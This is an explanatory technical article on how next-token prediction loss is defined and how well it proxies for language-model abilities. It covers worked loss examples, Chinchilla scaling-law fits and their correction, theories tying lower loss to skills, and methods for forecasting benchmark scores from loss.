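# Next-token prediction loss as a proxy for useful language-model capabilities

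## What next-token loss measures

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Tokens are the units that a program called a tokenizer splits text into, such as a common word, a piece of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. During pretraining, developers run the model over a corpus, a very large collection of web pages, books, code and other writing. They adjust its parameters (the numbers inside the network, also called weights) to give more probability to the token that actually came next, which produces a base model. Post-training then adapts the base model, either by fine-tuning it on chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, which makes those of the model's own answers that earn a reward more likely. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training.

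Pretraining lowers a model's next-token loss, but people want the finished system to give correct answers, reason soundly, and write working code. Researchers test for these abilities with downstream tasks, which are sets of problems scored by accuracy, by exact match with a reference answer, or by running the model's code against tests. Researchers disagree about how good a proxy the loss is for task scores, and much of the disagreement depends on what the loss does and does not measure.

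### From probabilities to a single number

For a text of T tokens, the next-token loss is the mean, over all positions, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token | the text before it)

Next-token loss, also called cross-entropy, is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the total loss, a token given probability 0.5 adds 0.69 nats, and a token given probability 0.001 adds 6.9, so confident errors raise the loss sharply. The product of the token probabilities is the probability of the whole text, so lowering the loss is the same as raising the likelihood of the corpus. The formula doesn't refer to meaning or even to language, and *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026) applies it unchanged to models of particle jets in physics.

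Take the words "the cat sat down", and suppose that a tokenizer makes one token of each word, with the space before a word belonging to that word. A model might give these probabilities:

| Token | Probability given the text before it | Minus log, in nats | Minus log, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1/8 | 2.08 | 3 |
| cat | 1/32 | 3.47 | 5 |
| sat | 1/4 | 1.39 | 2 |
| down | 1/4 | 1.39 | 2 |

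The total is 8.32 nats, and dividing it by the four tokens gives the loss, 2.08 nats per token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Here it is 8, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among eight tokens. Bits per byte is the total in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes. The total is 12 bits, and the four words and three spaces take up 16 bytes, so the figure is 12/16, or 0.75.

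Bits per byte is used because tokenizers differ. If another tokenizer split the same words into two tokens, and its model gave the whole phrase the same probability, the loss would be 4.16 nats per token and the perplexity 64, even though the prediction would be no worse. Bits per byte would still be 0.75.

### A floor above zero

No model can bring the loss on ordinary text down to zero, because the text itself is partly unpredictable. Suppose that after "the cat sat" half of all writers go on with "down", a quarter with "on" and a quarter with "still". A model that had these proportions exactly right would still incur an average loss of 1.04 nats at this position. That quantity is the entropy of the next token. Now take a model that gives "down" a quarter, "on" a half and "still" a quarter. Its average loss is 1.21 nats, and the extra 0.17 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the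 true distribution to the model, the price of having the proportions wrong. The same split holds in general:

loss = entropy of the text + KL divergence from the true distribution to the model

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) interprets the loss as the entropy of the data plus this divergence, for models of images, video and mathematics as well as text.

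For real text, nobody knows how much of the total loss is entropy and how much is KL divergence, because the split depends on the true probabilities. A corpus contains only samples from them, and most long passages occur once. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) notes that one cannot tell how much of a model's loss on a single word was avoidable without asking people how they would have continued the text. Chen, Huang and colleagues explain in *The Coverage Principle* (2025) that because the KL divergence cannot in general be estimated, developers track cross-entropy, which can be estimated and is never smaller than the divergence. A loss of 2 nats might therefore come from a nearly perfect predictor of very varied text or from a mediocre predictor of repetitive text.

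The floor also depends on how much preceding text the model can use. Extra context never raises the entropy of the next token and usually lowers it. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) accounts for this by treating the loss as an average over context lengths, each with its own floor that the model approaches from above. Some loss is also unavoidable on tasks where the right answer depends partly on taste or on facts the question leaves out. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) concludes that when a task requires a loss below its floor, the remedy is to change the task.

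### An average, and always over some particular text

The mean loss weights every token equally, but most tokens have little to do with any ability a user cares about. Chen and colleagues note that most tokens are almost fully determined by the preceding text, and only a few have high entropy. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and that training raises the model's probability for it from 0.1 to 0.9. The model now usually gets the answer right instead of wrong, but the mean loss has fallen by only about 0.002 nats. Slightly better prediction of commas could reduce the loss by the same amount.

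Averaging per token also hides how small gaps add up over long sequences. A gap of 0.01 nats per token between the loss and its floor adds up to 10 nats over a thousand-token answer, so the model typically gives such an answer about 22,000 times less probability than the true distribution does. Chen and colleagues point out that the loss per token can stay modest while the loss on a whole sequence generally grows with its length.

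A model's loss can vary widely with the kind of text used to measure it. Developers usually report loss on validation text, which they hold out of training and which may or may not resemble the training corpus. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports that Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, had a loss of 0.337 bits per byte on code from GitHub and 1.111 on a set of mathematics problems. Losses on different corpora are not directly comparable, because the lowest achievable loss differs between them. Code is full of repetition, which makes it easier to predict, so Chinchilla's lower loss on code does not mean it was better at programming than at mathematics.

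Changing the validation text can even reverse which of two models has the lower loss. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced the varied 825-gibibyte text collection of the same name, compared models trained on about 40 gigabytes of text from each of three corpora. On text from the Pile, the model trained on raw web pages did better than the one trained on CC-100, an English web corpus (1.12 bits per byte against 1.31). On WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the CC-100 model did much better, with a perplexity of 8.27 against 11.75. Neither ranking is more correct than the other, so any comparison of two models' losses should specify the validation text.

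### How loss falls with scale

On a fixed kind of text, loss falls with the size of the model and the amount of training data so regularly that a short formula describes it. Researchers call such a formula a scaling law. The best known comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

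where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E stands for the floor, which they identify with the "entropy of natural text". The second term is the loss that a network of only N parameters cannot avoid however long it trains, and the third is the loss that remains because training stopped after D tokens. The constants they printed were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

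For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94 nats per token, a perplexity of about 7. Most of this loss is the first term, the floor that more parameters and text cannot lower. Because the exponents are small, halving the second term takes nearly eight times as many parameters, and halving the third takes about twelve times as much text.

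These constants are now mainly of historical interest, though the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still prints them. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original training runs from the positions and colours of points in a published figure and refitted the formula, obtaining E = 1.82 and β = 0.37, with α almost unchanged at 0.35. The results differed because rounding β to two decimals had biased the printed formula and because the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors later confirmed.

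For Chinchilla, the corrected formula gives a loss of about 1.97 nats, close to the original formula's 1.94. But only 0.16 nats of that loss is above the floor, compared with 0.25 in the original, so the corrected estimate of how much loss a better model could remove is more than a third smaller.

The correction strengthened the case for the 2022 paper's famous advice to increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant as compute grows only if α and β are nearly equal, as they are in the new fit. The new fit also implies about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used to train Chinchilla, whereas the old constants implied about 70.

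Fitted loss curves are less reliable when extrapolated beyond the data. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and searched for other constants that fit each set at least as well as those from the standard procedure. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute in the data. Depending on the set, equally good fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Part of that spread reflects imperfect fitting, but ambiguity remains even among fits very close to the optimum. Much of the difficulty comes from estimating the floor. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, estimated it from independent samples of small training runs and got widely varying values, although the curves agreed well near the data.

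Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, argue that the law fails for very large models, whose loss falls more slowly than the law predicts. They attribute the slowdown to the fact that only one component of cross-entropy follows a power law, and its share of the total shrinks as models grow. On a plot of loss alone, this slowdown would be hard to distinguish from a higher floor than expected. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, finds that choices about the formula, training set-up and fitting method can change a study's conclusions, and that many papers do not report these choices.

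### Three uses of a proxy

A proxy is a quantity that people track in place of another that is harder to observe. Loss is an attractive proxy because it takes little compute to measure, is available throughout training, and does not require anyone to write test questions. People use it to forecast how well a model will do on downstream tasks, often before the model exists, and to choose between architectures, training recipes or checkpoints. They also use it as the training objective, since pretraining adjusts the model's weights to reduce it.

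Forecasting a score from the loss requires a stable relation between the two. Choosing between models requires only that the model with the lower loss also be the more capable one. Training on the loss works if reducing it gives the model useful abilities, even if no one could infer those abilities from the final loss.

Chinchilla's results show that loss can help choose between models without forecasting their benchmark scores. Its predecessor Gopher had four times the parameters and about the same training compute, and the 2022 formula puts Gopher's loss roughly 0.06 nats higher. Because loss can be an imperfect proxy, as *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) remarks, Hoffmann and colleagues also compared the two models on downstream tasks. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0. The losses implied that order, but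 no one could have predicted from a 0.06-nat difference that Chinchilla would score 7.6 points higher overall, or that it would do worse in four subjects, including formal logic.

Lourie and colleagues argue that models with equal loss on the same corpus tend to perform similarly, so a researcher who wants to improve an architecture can choose between architectures by comparing losses, without being able to predict any particular ability. They add that this argument no longer holds once the pretraining data change.

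Loss can also be a good training objective but a misleading criterion for choosing between checkpoints. Chen and colleagues trained a model on a graph-reasoning task and found that its coverage could get worse even as the KL divergence kept falling. Coverage is the degree to which a model gives good answers enough probability to appear among a limited number of samples. The checkpoint with the lowest divergence was not the best one to sample from. Yet their main theorem, which assumes that some model in the class matches the data distribution exactly, shows that maximizing likelihood leads towards good coverage, and can do so even when the cross-entropy of whole sequences remains very large.

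## Why better prediction should bring more ability

Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher and scored higher on exam questions, but the definition of next-token loss doesn't guarantee that a model with lower loss will score higher. The reasons to expect it are an informal argument, a theorem about classification, and two theories of how models acquire skills. Each depends on assumptions about text or about how models learn from it.

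### The detective story

The informal argument comes from Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist when he made it to Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, in a conversation transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). His example is a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and unclear clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and starts to name the culprit, and the next word is the name. Sutskever argued that as a network gets better at predicting such words, its understanding of the text keeps increasing.

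Sutskever made a more general argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. He reasoned that what people write depends on their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a network that predicts their writing well enough must somehow represent those causes. As evidence, he had told Huang about an early OpenAI experiment in which a small recurrent network learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was positive or negative.

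The argument is sound for a perfect predictor. If only the clues in a detective novel settle who did it, no model can reach the lowest possible loss on the culprit's name without using them. But an imperfect model can lower its loss without following the plot. Giving equal probability to each of six suspects results in a loss of 1.79 nats, far less than spreading the probability evenly over all the names in the language. The model might get below 1.79 by favouring the least suspicious character, since writers of such novels often make that character the culprit.

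Sutskever has qualified the argument himself. He told Huang that a pretrained network continues a text as a random internet page might, and that making it a truthful and helpful assistant requires a second stage of training. In a later interview with Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*), he said that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

### A guarantee for classification tasks

Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, proved a version of the claim for tasks that sort texts into classes. They observed that many such tasks can be done by completing a sentence. To tell whether a film review is favourable, for example, one can append "This movie is" and check whether "good" or "boring" is the more likely next word. More generally, one can give each word in the vocabulary a weight, positive if it suggests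 one class and negative if it suggests the other, and choose the class by the sign of the weighted sum of the words' probabilities.

A classification task is called natural if a weighted sum of the true next-word probabilities can solve it well. Specifically, a task is (τ, B)-natural if some set of weights, each at most B in absolute value, gives an average classification loss of at most τ. B can be small when the words that indicate the class have much of the probability. That may be why adding a prompt such as "This movie is" helps, since without it most of the probability goes to words like "The" that start a new sentence.

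A real model has only approximate probabilities. Let ε be its excess loss, the part above the floor. The theorem then states that

classification loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε/γ)

where γ measures how well the corpus covers the task. If the task's texts make up a thousandth of the corpus, γ is 0.001.

The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that two distributions with a small KL divergence must assign similar probabilities. Similar probabilities give similar weighted sums, and so a similar classification loss. The factor γ appears because the model might make all its errors on the task's texts, and its average squared error there would then be 1/γ times the average over the corpus.

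The bound shows that lower loss helps, but it is too loose to give useful numbers for real models. For example, it can be applied to hinge loss, a common measure of classification error on which pure guessing scores 1 when the classes are balanced. If B is 1, the smallest value that allows a perfect score, and γ is 0.001, keeping the second term down to 0.1 requires an excess loss of at most 0.000005 nats. The corrected estimate of Chinchilla's excess loss was 0.16 nats, about 32,000 times as much. Saunshi and colleagues also prove a tighter bound that depends on where the model's errors fall. If the errors are spread evenly over the corpus, γ is effectively close to 1, but an excess loss of 0.16 nats still gives a second term of 0.57.

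Their experiments give better support to the premise that classification resembles sentence completion. On a standard set of film-review sentences, a classifier that used only the probabilities a small GPT-2 model gave to at most 30 chosen words was correct 82.6 percent of the time, and 85.4 percent with a prompt added. A control classifier that used 768 random combinations of all the output probabilities reached only 67.5 percent without the prompt. A classifier that used the model's 768 internal features did better than either, at 87.5 percent. The theory does not fully explain that advantage, and a model could in principle predict perfectly and still have poor internal features. The theorem also does not cover tasks that require a long written answer.

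### Skills mixed at random

Sanjeev Arora, who co-authored that theorem, later developed a theory of language skills in general with Anirudh Goyal. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* takes the scaling law as given and works out what a fall in loss implies for a model's skills.

The argument links misunderstanding to excess loss, which is the part of a model's loss above the minimum set by the unpredictability of text. In an example by the computer scientist Terry Winograd, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence". Readers know that "they" means the councilmen. If a model is asked who feared violence and gives each group a probability of one half, its loss on the answer is 0.69 nats, all of it excess. Ambiguous pronouns are common, so a model that cannot resolve them should also predict the surrounding text badly in many places.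 This helps to explain how a tiny fall in total loss can bring a large change in behaviour, because most of the total is the unavoidable minimum and the mistakes add only to the small part above it.

Arora and Goyal generalize from such examples. They assume that a model's average loss on multiple-choice questions about a text closely tracks its excess loss on the text itself, and the rest of their theory depends on this assumption. They prove that suitable questions exist, but the proof uses artificial questions about which group of words the next word belongs to.

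Next they treat language as a large collection of passages, each of which requires k skills drawn at random from a long list. Understanding Winograd's sentence, for instance, requires resolving a pronoun, knowing what "because" implies, and knowing something about permits and demonstrations. They define a model's competence at a skill as its success rate on questions about passages that require it.

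If the model fails on 5 percent of passages, it could still be much worse at a few skills, because the failures might all be on passages that need those skills. But the random mixing of skills limits how many can be badly affected at once. With eight skills per passage, Arora and Goyal's condition guarantees that, for at least 80 percent of skills, the model fails on no more than about 17 percent of the passages that need that skill. If the model fails on 10 percent of all passages, this limit rises to about 31 percent.

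The same reasoning extends to combinations of skills. A pair of passages is about twice as likely to contain a failure as a single passage, so a model with half the excess loss fails on pairs about as often as the original model failed on single passages. The guarantee that held for the original model on single skills therefore holds for the new model on pairs of skills. Under the 2022 scaling law, increasing both parameters and data tenfold roughly halves the excess loss. One such increase brings pairs of skills to the level that single skills had before, and a second brings sets of four to that level. With 10,000 skills, the possible sets of eight far outnumber the tokens in any corpus, so a model competent at most of them must be able to combine skills in ways that did not appear in its training data.

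These guarantees hold on average over text like the training corpus, and they do not identify the skills in the remaining 20 percent. Arora and Goyal acknowledge that, as the overall loss falls, the theory cannot predict how fast the loss falls on one kind of text, such as mathematics.

### Skills learned one at a time

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, try to derive the scaling law instead of assuming it. They suppose that a network's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces called quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a procedure for adding numbers, and a network either has it or lacks it. They also assume that networks first learn the quanta that reduce the loss most, and that the frequency with which quanta are needed follows a power law, so the k-th most used quantum matters for a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1) for some positive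 α.

These assumptions produce a smooth curve. Suppose that learning a quantum lowers the loss from b to a on the tokens that need it. A network with the first n quanta then has loss a on the tokens they cover and loss b on all the others. The share of those other tokens is the sum of the frequencies from k = n + 1 onwards, which is roughly proportional to n^−α. The mean loss is therefore

loss ≈ a + c × n^−α

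where c is a constant. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the size of the network, and the loss above the floor falls as a power of size with exponent α. For data the exponent is smaller, α/(α+1), because each quantum needs some minimum number of examples and the rarer ones take a larger corpus to supply them.

Michaud and colleagues first built an artificial problem that fits these assumptions. In each of its 500 subtasks, a network must determine whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones is odd or even. The frequencies of the subtasks follow a power law. When they trained small networks on this problem, the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. These drops came at different times for different subtasks, and the mean loss fell smoothly.

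The evidence from real language models is weaker. The team measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for models from Pythia, a suite of open models of different sizes. On some tokens the loss dropped abruptly at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. The theory fits this result only if most tokens depend on many quanta at once.

They also tried to find the quanta directly, by taking 10,000 tokens and grouping those that would change the smallest model's parameters in similar ways during training. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a numerical sequence. If the groups are quanta, their sizes should fall with rank as a power law, and the scaling curve measured for Pythia implies an exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent was about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The researchers found this encouraging, but the test could hardly distinguish one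 scaling law from another. The exponent of 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for model size would imply −1.34, which is also within the margin.

Michaud and colleagues think their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they allow that a smooth process might explain the data more simply. They also treat the quanta as independent, although some skills presumably build on others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that their theory predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The paper offers an alternative in which, with some adaptive training algorithms, the time needed to learn the n-th skill grows only in proportion to n.

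### How little a rare skill weighs

In the quantization model, the order in which a network learns skills depends on how much each one reduces the loss, not on how useful it is to users. A skill that decides one token in 100,000, and lowers the loss on that token by 4 nats, lowers the mean loss by 0.00004 nats. By the 2022 formula, training Chinchilla on about 0.1% more text would have lowered its loss by the same amount. The culprit's name in Sutskever's example is about as rare, since it is one word in a novel that may be 100,000 words long.

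Most skills help predict more than one token. A reader who has followed the plot of a detective story can better predict who will lie to the detective and who will leave the room, as well as the culprit's name at the end. A model that cannot resolve pronouns will predict worse on almost every page. The argument that better prediction brings ability is therefore strongest for skills that ordinary text constantly requires, and weakest for specialist skills that rarely affect the text in the corpus. Developers can make a skill matter more for prediction by adding training text that requires it. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast when a capability will appear by estimating how often it would help predict the training corpus.

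### People are poor predictors of text

Ability does not seem to require good next-token prediction, since capable people are worse at it than even small language models. For *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) paid 60 people, some of them staff or advisers of their own laboratory, to read passages from a collection of web pages and guess each next token, showing them the right answer after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, the participants' average accuracy was 29 percent, while GPT-3 scored 56 percent on the same collection. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has only 125 million parameters, did better than every participant. Practice made little difference, since the seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens scored between 26 and 32 percent.

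Part of the gap may arise because tokens often split words in unfamiliar places. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens.

Accuracy also ignores the probabilities given to all the other tokens, so a second experiment estimated human perplexity. People can't state 50,000 probabilities for every word, so 54 participants instead saw a passage with two possible next tokens, the real one and one produced by a small GPT-2 model, and gave the odds between them. The researchers used these odds to estimate the probability people gave to the real token. People again did worse than relatively small models such as GPT-2-large. The estimate is rough because it treats all participants as having the same probabilities and uses only 120 passages, but the researchers judged the gap too large for errors in their method to explain.

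A model with 125 million parameters predicts web text better than a competent adult, yet few people would trust it over that adult to answer questions or write code. Matching or beating human loss is therefore no evidence of human-level ability. Some of the model's advantage may lie in knowledge that people rarely need, such as how often uncommon names occur. This comparison with people doesn't contradict the claim that a language model becomes more capable as its own loss falls.

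### When training misses the solution

Even if the best possible predictor would have an ability, training may not find that predictor. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) ask whether training produces a good next-token predictor at all. They distinguish this problem from the more familiar objection that small errors accumulate as a model writes. A model that gets 1 percent of tokens wrong has a more than 86 percent chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens, but it still predicts each token well, and a procedure that checks its output and backtracks might recover a correct answer.

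The test is a path-finding puzzle. Several separate paths lead outwards from a central starting point, and one of them ends at the goal. The model receives a scrambled list of the links between points, along with the start and the goal, and must write out the path from start to goal. An easy method is to trace the path backwards from the goal and then reverse it, because each point along the way has only one link leading back towards the centre.

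Standard training lets the model avoid learning to plan the path. In a method called teacher forcing, the model is given all the correct tokens before the one it has to predict. Once it has the first step of the path, it can get each later step by looking up the one link that leads onwards from the last point, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's involuntary cues. The cheat works for every step except the first, which is the only one that requires looking ahead. The model then no longer learns anything about planning from the later steps, and the first step becomes very hard to learn by itself.

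Models of two different designs, the Transformer and Mamba, failed on new puzzles of the same kind as those in training. The average loss can make such a failure look mild. With five paths of five steps each, a model that guesses the first step and relies on the cheat for the rest has a loss of 1.61 nats on the first step and almost none afterwards. Its average loss is only 0.32 nats per step, although it reaches the goal one time in five.

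Bachmann and Nagarajan overcame the failure in some settings by training the model to predict several future tokens at once, without showing it the correct ones in between. This suggests that the failure comes from how the model learns. A model that found the path every time would still have a lower loss than one that guessed. The difficulty also depends on the order in which the answer is written. If the training text gave the path from the goal back to the start, each step would be a simple lookup, with no need to look ahead. Text that works through a problem before stating the answer may avoid the difficulty in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that writing a story, where early scenes have to prepare for a later ending, poses the same problem as their puzzle.

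## Forecasting test scores from loss

Theories of skill learning suggest that scores should rise as loss falls, but none of them predicts a particular model's score on a particular test. Developers want that number before they pay for a large training run. They estimate it by training small models, measuring their losses and scores, and extending the trend to the size they plan to build. Researchers chose the formulas for these trends because they fit the data, and have not derived them from an account of how models learn. The formulas work well over a limited range and for suitable tests.

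### Early forecasts and correlations

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 included forecasts of the model's loss and of its score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems graded by running the model's code. OpenAI forecast the loss using a power law in training compute plus a constant. It forecast the coding score directly from compute, without using the loss. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI fitted a power law to the average logarithm of smaller models' pass rates and extrapolated from runs with a thousandth of the compute. The average was predictable, although the pass rate on some individual problems did not improve steadily with scale.

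Other early work compared finished models. A model's loss on a text, measured in bits, is also the length to which it could compress that text, because an ideal compression program uses more bits for tokens to which the model assigns lower probability. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) reports that benchmark scores are close to linear in bits per character. The correlation was −0.95 for TriviaQA, which asks trivia questions, −0.89 for MMLU, and −0.88 for HellaSwag, which asks for the sensible continuation of a short everyday scene. It was −0.9 or stronger on each coding benchmark. For MMLU, measuring compression on textbooks instead of web pages strengthened the correlation to −0.93, so the choice of validation text mattered here too.

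Even when loss correlates strongly with test scores, predictions for individual models can be far off. With a correlation of −0.88, differences in loss account for just over three quarters of the variance in scores. If the scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, a straight-line fit would still typically miss by about 7 points. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) also objects that this line of work treated code as a kind of natural language, although code has strict formal syntax and expresses its abstractions in explicit functions and classes.

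### From loss to average error

In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) removed many of the differences between models by training all 104 themselves, using one tokenizer and one basic design. The models had 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on three public corpora. The researchers' method first forecasts loss from compute, then converts that loss into a test score.

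Training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), is roughly C = 6ND for N parameters and D tokens. Compute alone does not settle the loss, because developers often train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter to get a model that is cheap to run. Gadre and colleagues therefore include the ratio M = D/N. They start from the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, assume that its two exponents are equal, and substitute N = √(C/6M) and D = √(CM/6). The result is

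L(C, M) = E + (a × M^η + b × M^−η) × C^−η

where η is half the original exponent. At any fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the loss above the floor E falls as the same power of compute. Changing the ratio only multiplies it by a constant.

The second formula turns loss into error:

Err(L) = ε − k × exp(−γL)

Err is the share of wrong answers, averaged over a set of tests. ε, k and γ are constants fitted to the small models. A very poor model has an error near ε. As the loss falls, the exponential term grows and the error drops. In terms of perplexity (PP), the error is ε − k × PP^−γ.

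Gadre and colleagues use a simple case from earlier work by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo to show how such a formula could arise. Suppose a test requires an exact answer of ℓ tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 1/PP. The whole answer has probability PP^−ℓ, so the error is 1 − PP^−ℓ, which is the formula with ε and k equal to 1 and γ equal to ℓ. For real tests, researchers have to estimate all three constants from data.

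An example with illustrative numbers shows how the two formulas work together. The floor is 1.8 nats, η is 0.13, and a small model has a loss of 3.0, which is 1.2 above the floor. Training a larger model with 20 times the compute, at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, divides that gap by 20^0.13, or about 1.48, so the larger model should have a loss of 1.8 + 0.81 = 2.61. If ε is 0.85, k is 2 and γ is 0.7, the small model's error is 0.85 − 2 × exp(−2.1), or 60.5 percent, and the forecast for the larger model is 52.8 percent. If the predicted loss were off by 0.02 nats, that forecast would change by only about half a percentage point.

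Gadre and colleagues fitted the loss formula to five small runs, which took about 100 hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU. They then forecast the losses of two much larger runs, one of which used 300 times as much compute as the five together. Both forecasts were off by 0.7 percent. To fit the second formula, they added a model with 1.4 billion parameters, which raised the total to about 1,000 A100 hours.

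Their main test of the full method used a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens. Training it took more than 20 times the compute of all the runs used for the forecast combined. They predicted its average error over 17 tasks to within 0.05 percent of the true value. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, their prediction was off by 3.6 percent. These are relative errors, so if that model got half its answers wrong, the forecast would be off by 1.8 percentage points.

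The 0.05 percent error was partly luck. For models trained on another of the three corpora, the same procedure had an error of 2.9 percent. When Gadre and colleagues left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the second fit, the error on the main test rose from 0.05 to 10.6 percent. A few very small models were enough to forecast loss, but forecasting scores required a larger one that took more compute to train.

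Forecasts were much worse for single tasks than for the average. On HellaSwag, the predicted error rate was off by 26 to 82 percent, depending on the training corpus. The range was 5 to 29 percent on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Overestimates and underestimates presumably cancel when many tasks are averaged. Other researchers found that only 39 percent of individual tasks scale predictably.

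Forecasting an average can still help a developer choose which large model to train. In an appendix to the 2024 preprint, Gadre and colleagues ranked nine of their larger models by the error forecast for each model and by its actual error, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.88.

### From task loss to accuracy

To forecast a model's score on a single task, researchers often replace the loss on general text with task loss, which is the model's loss on a test's correct answers given the questions. Task loss leaves out text unrelated to the test, and it can fall smoothly while accuracy is still near chance.

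Meta used this approach for its Llama 3 models (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Its researchers trained small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOPs and fitted a linear relation between compute and task loss. They then fitted a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) from task loss to accuracy. For this second fit they added the older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute and so extended the curve towards stronger models. Because Llama 2 had a different data mix and tokenizer, this step assumes that the relation between task loss and accuracy holds across training recipes. Meta illustrated the method on ARC-Challenge, a harder companion to ARC-Easy.

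Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested the approach on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They trained a "ladder" of 16 models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four training lengths for each size. The targets were two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. Training the ladder took less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the two targets combined.

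They measured task loss in bits per byte of the correct answer and fitted it with the same kind of formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for ordinary loss. The second step used the sigmoid

accuracy = b + a / (1 + exp(k(L − L₀)))

where L is the task loss and L₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve. At high loss the accuracy is b, roughly the score from guessing, and at low loss it approaches a + b. Bhagia and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each benchmark, using about 1,400 checkpoints saved while the ladder models were training. Points from models of different sizes tended to fall on the same curve.

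The forecasts were off by an average of 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 for the larger one. For both models, they were within 2 points on MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA (physical common sense) and Social IQa (social common sense). The worst forecasts were on ARC-Challenge, where the predicted accuracy was about 17 percent too low in relative terms.

Task loss was not always the better intermediate step. For ARC-Challenge, using ordinary loss on C4, a corpus of web text, instead cut the relative error for the 7-billion-parameter model from 16.9 percent to 1.4 percent. Bhagia and colleagues suggest that the web text may overlap in subject with the questions. They also tried a version of task loss that takes the wrong answers into account. On MMLU, it raised the relative error for the 13-billion-parameter model from 0.7 percent to 20.2 percent, even though accuracy depends on whether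 the right answer scores higher than the wrong ones.

### How errors compound

A two-step forecast can go wrong in either step, and the second step can enlarge an error made in the first. Take a four-option test with the illustrative values a = 0.75, b = 0.25, k = 8 and L₀ = 0.8 bits per byte. A model with a task loss of 0.80 scores 62.5 percent. If the first step predicts a loss of 0.83 instead, the sigmoid gives 58.0 percent, so an error of less than 4 percent in the loss makes the predicted score 4.5 points too low. At a loss of 1.5, where the curve is nearly flat, the same error of 0.03 would change the predicted score by less than a tenth of a point.

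Bhagia and colleagues' results show that the effect of an error in predicted task loss on predicted accuracy depends on the curve's slope. For the larger model on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, their first step missed the task loss by 18.5 percent, but the final accuracy prediction was off by only 4.7 percent. Averaged over all eight benchmarks, the first step missed the two target models' task losses by 5.2 and 6.6 percent. When the researchers used the measured task loss instead of the predicted one, the sigmoid alone missed the accuracies by 3.7 and 3.5 percent.

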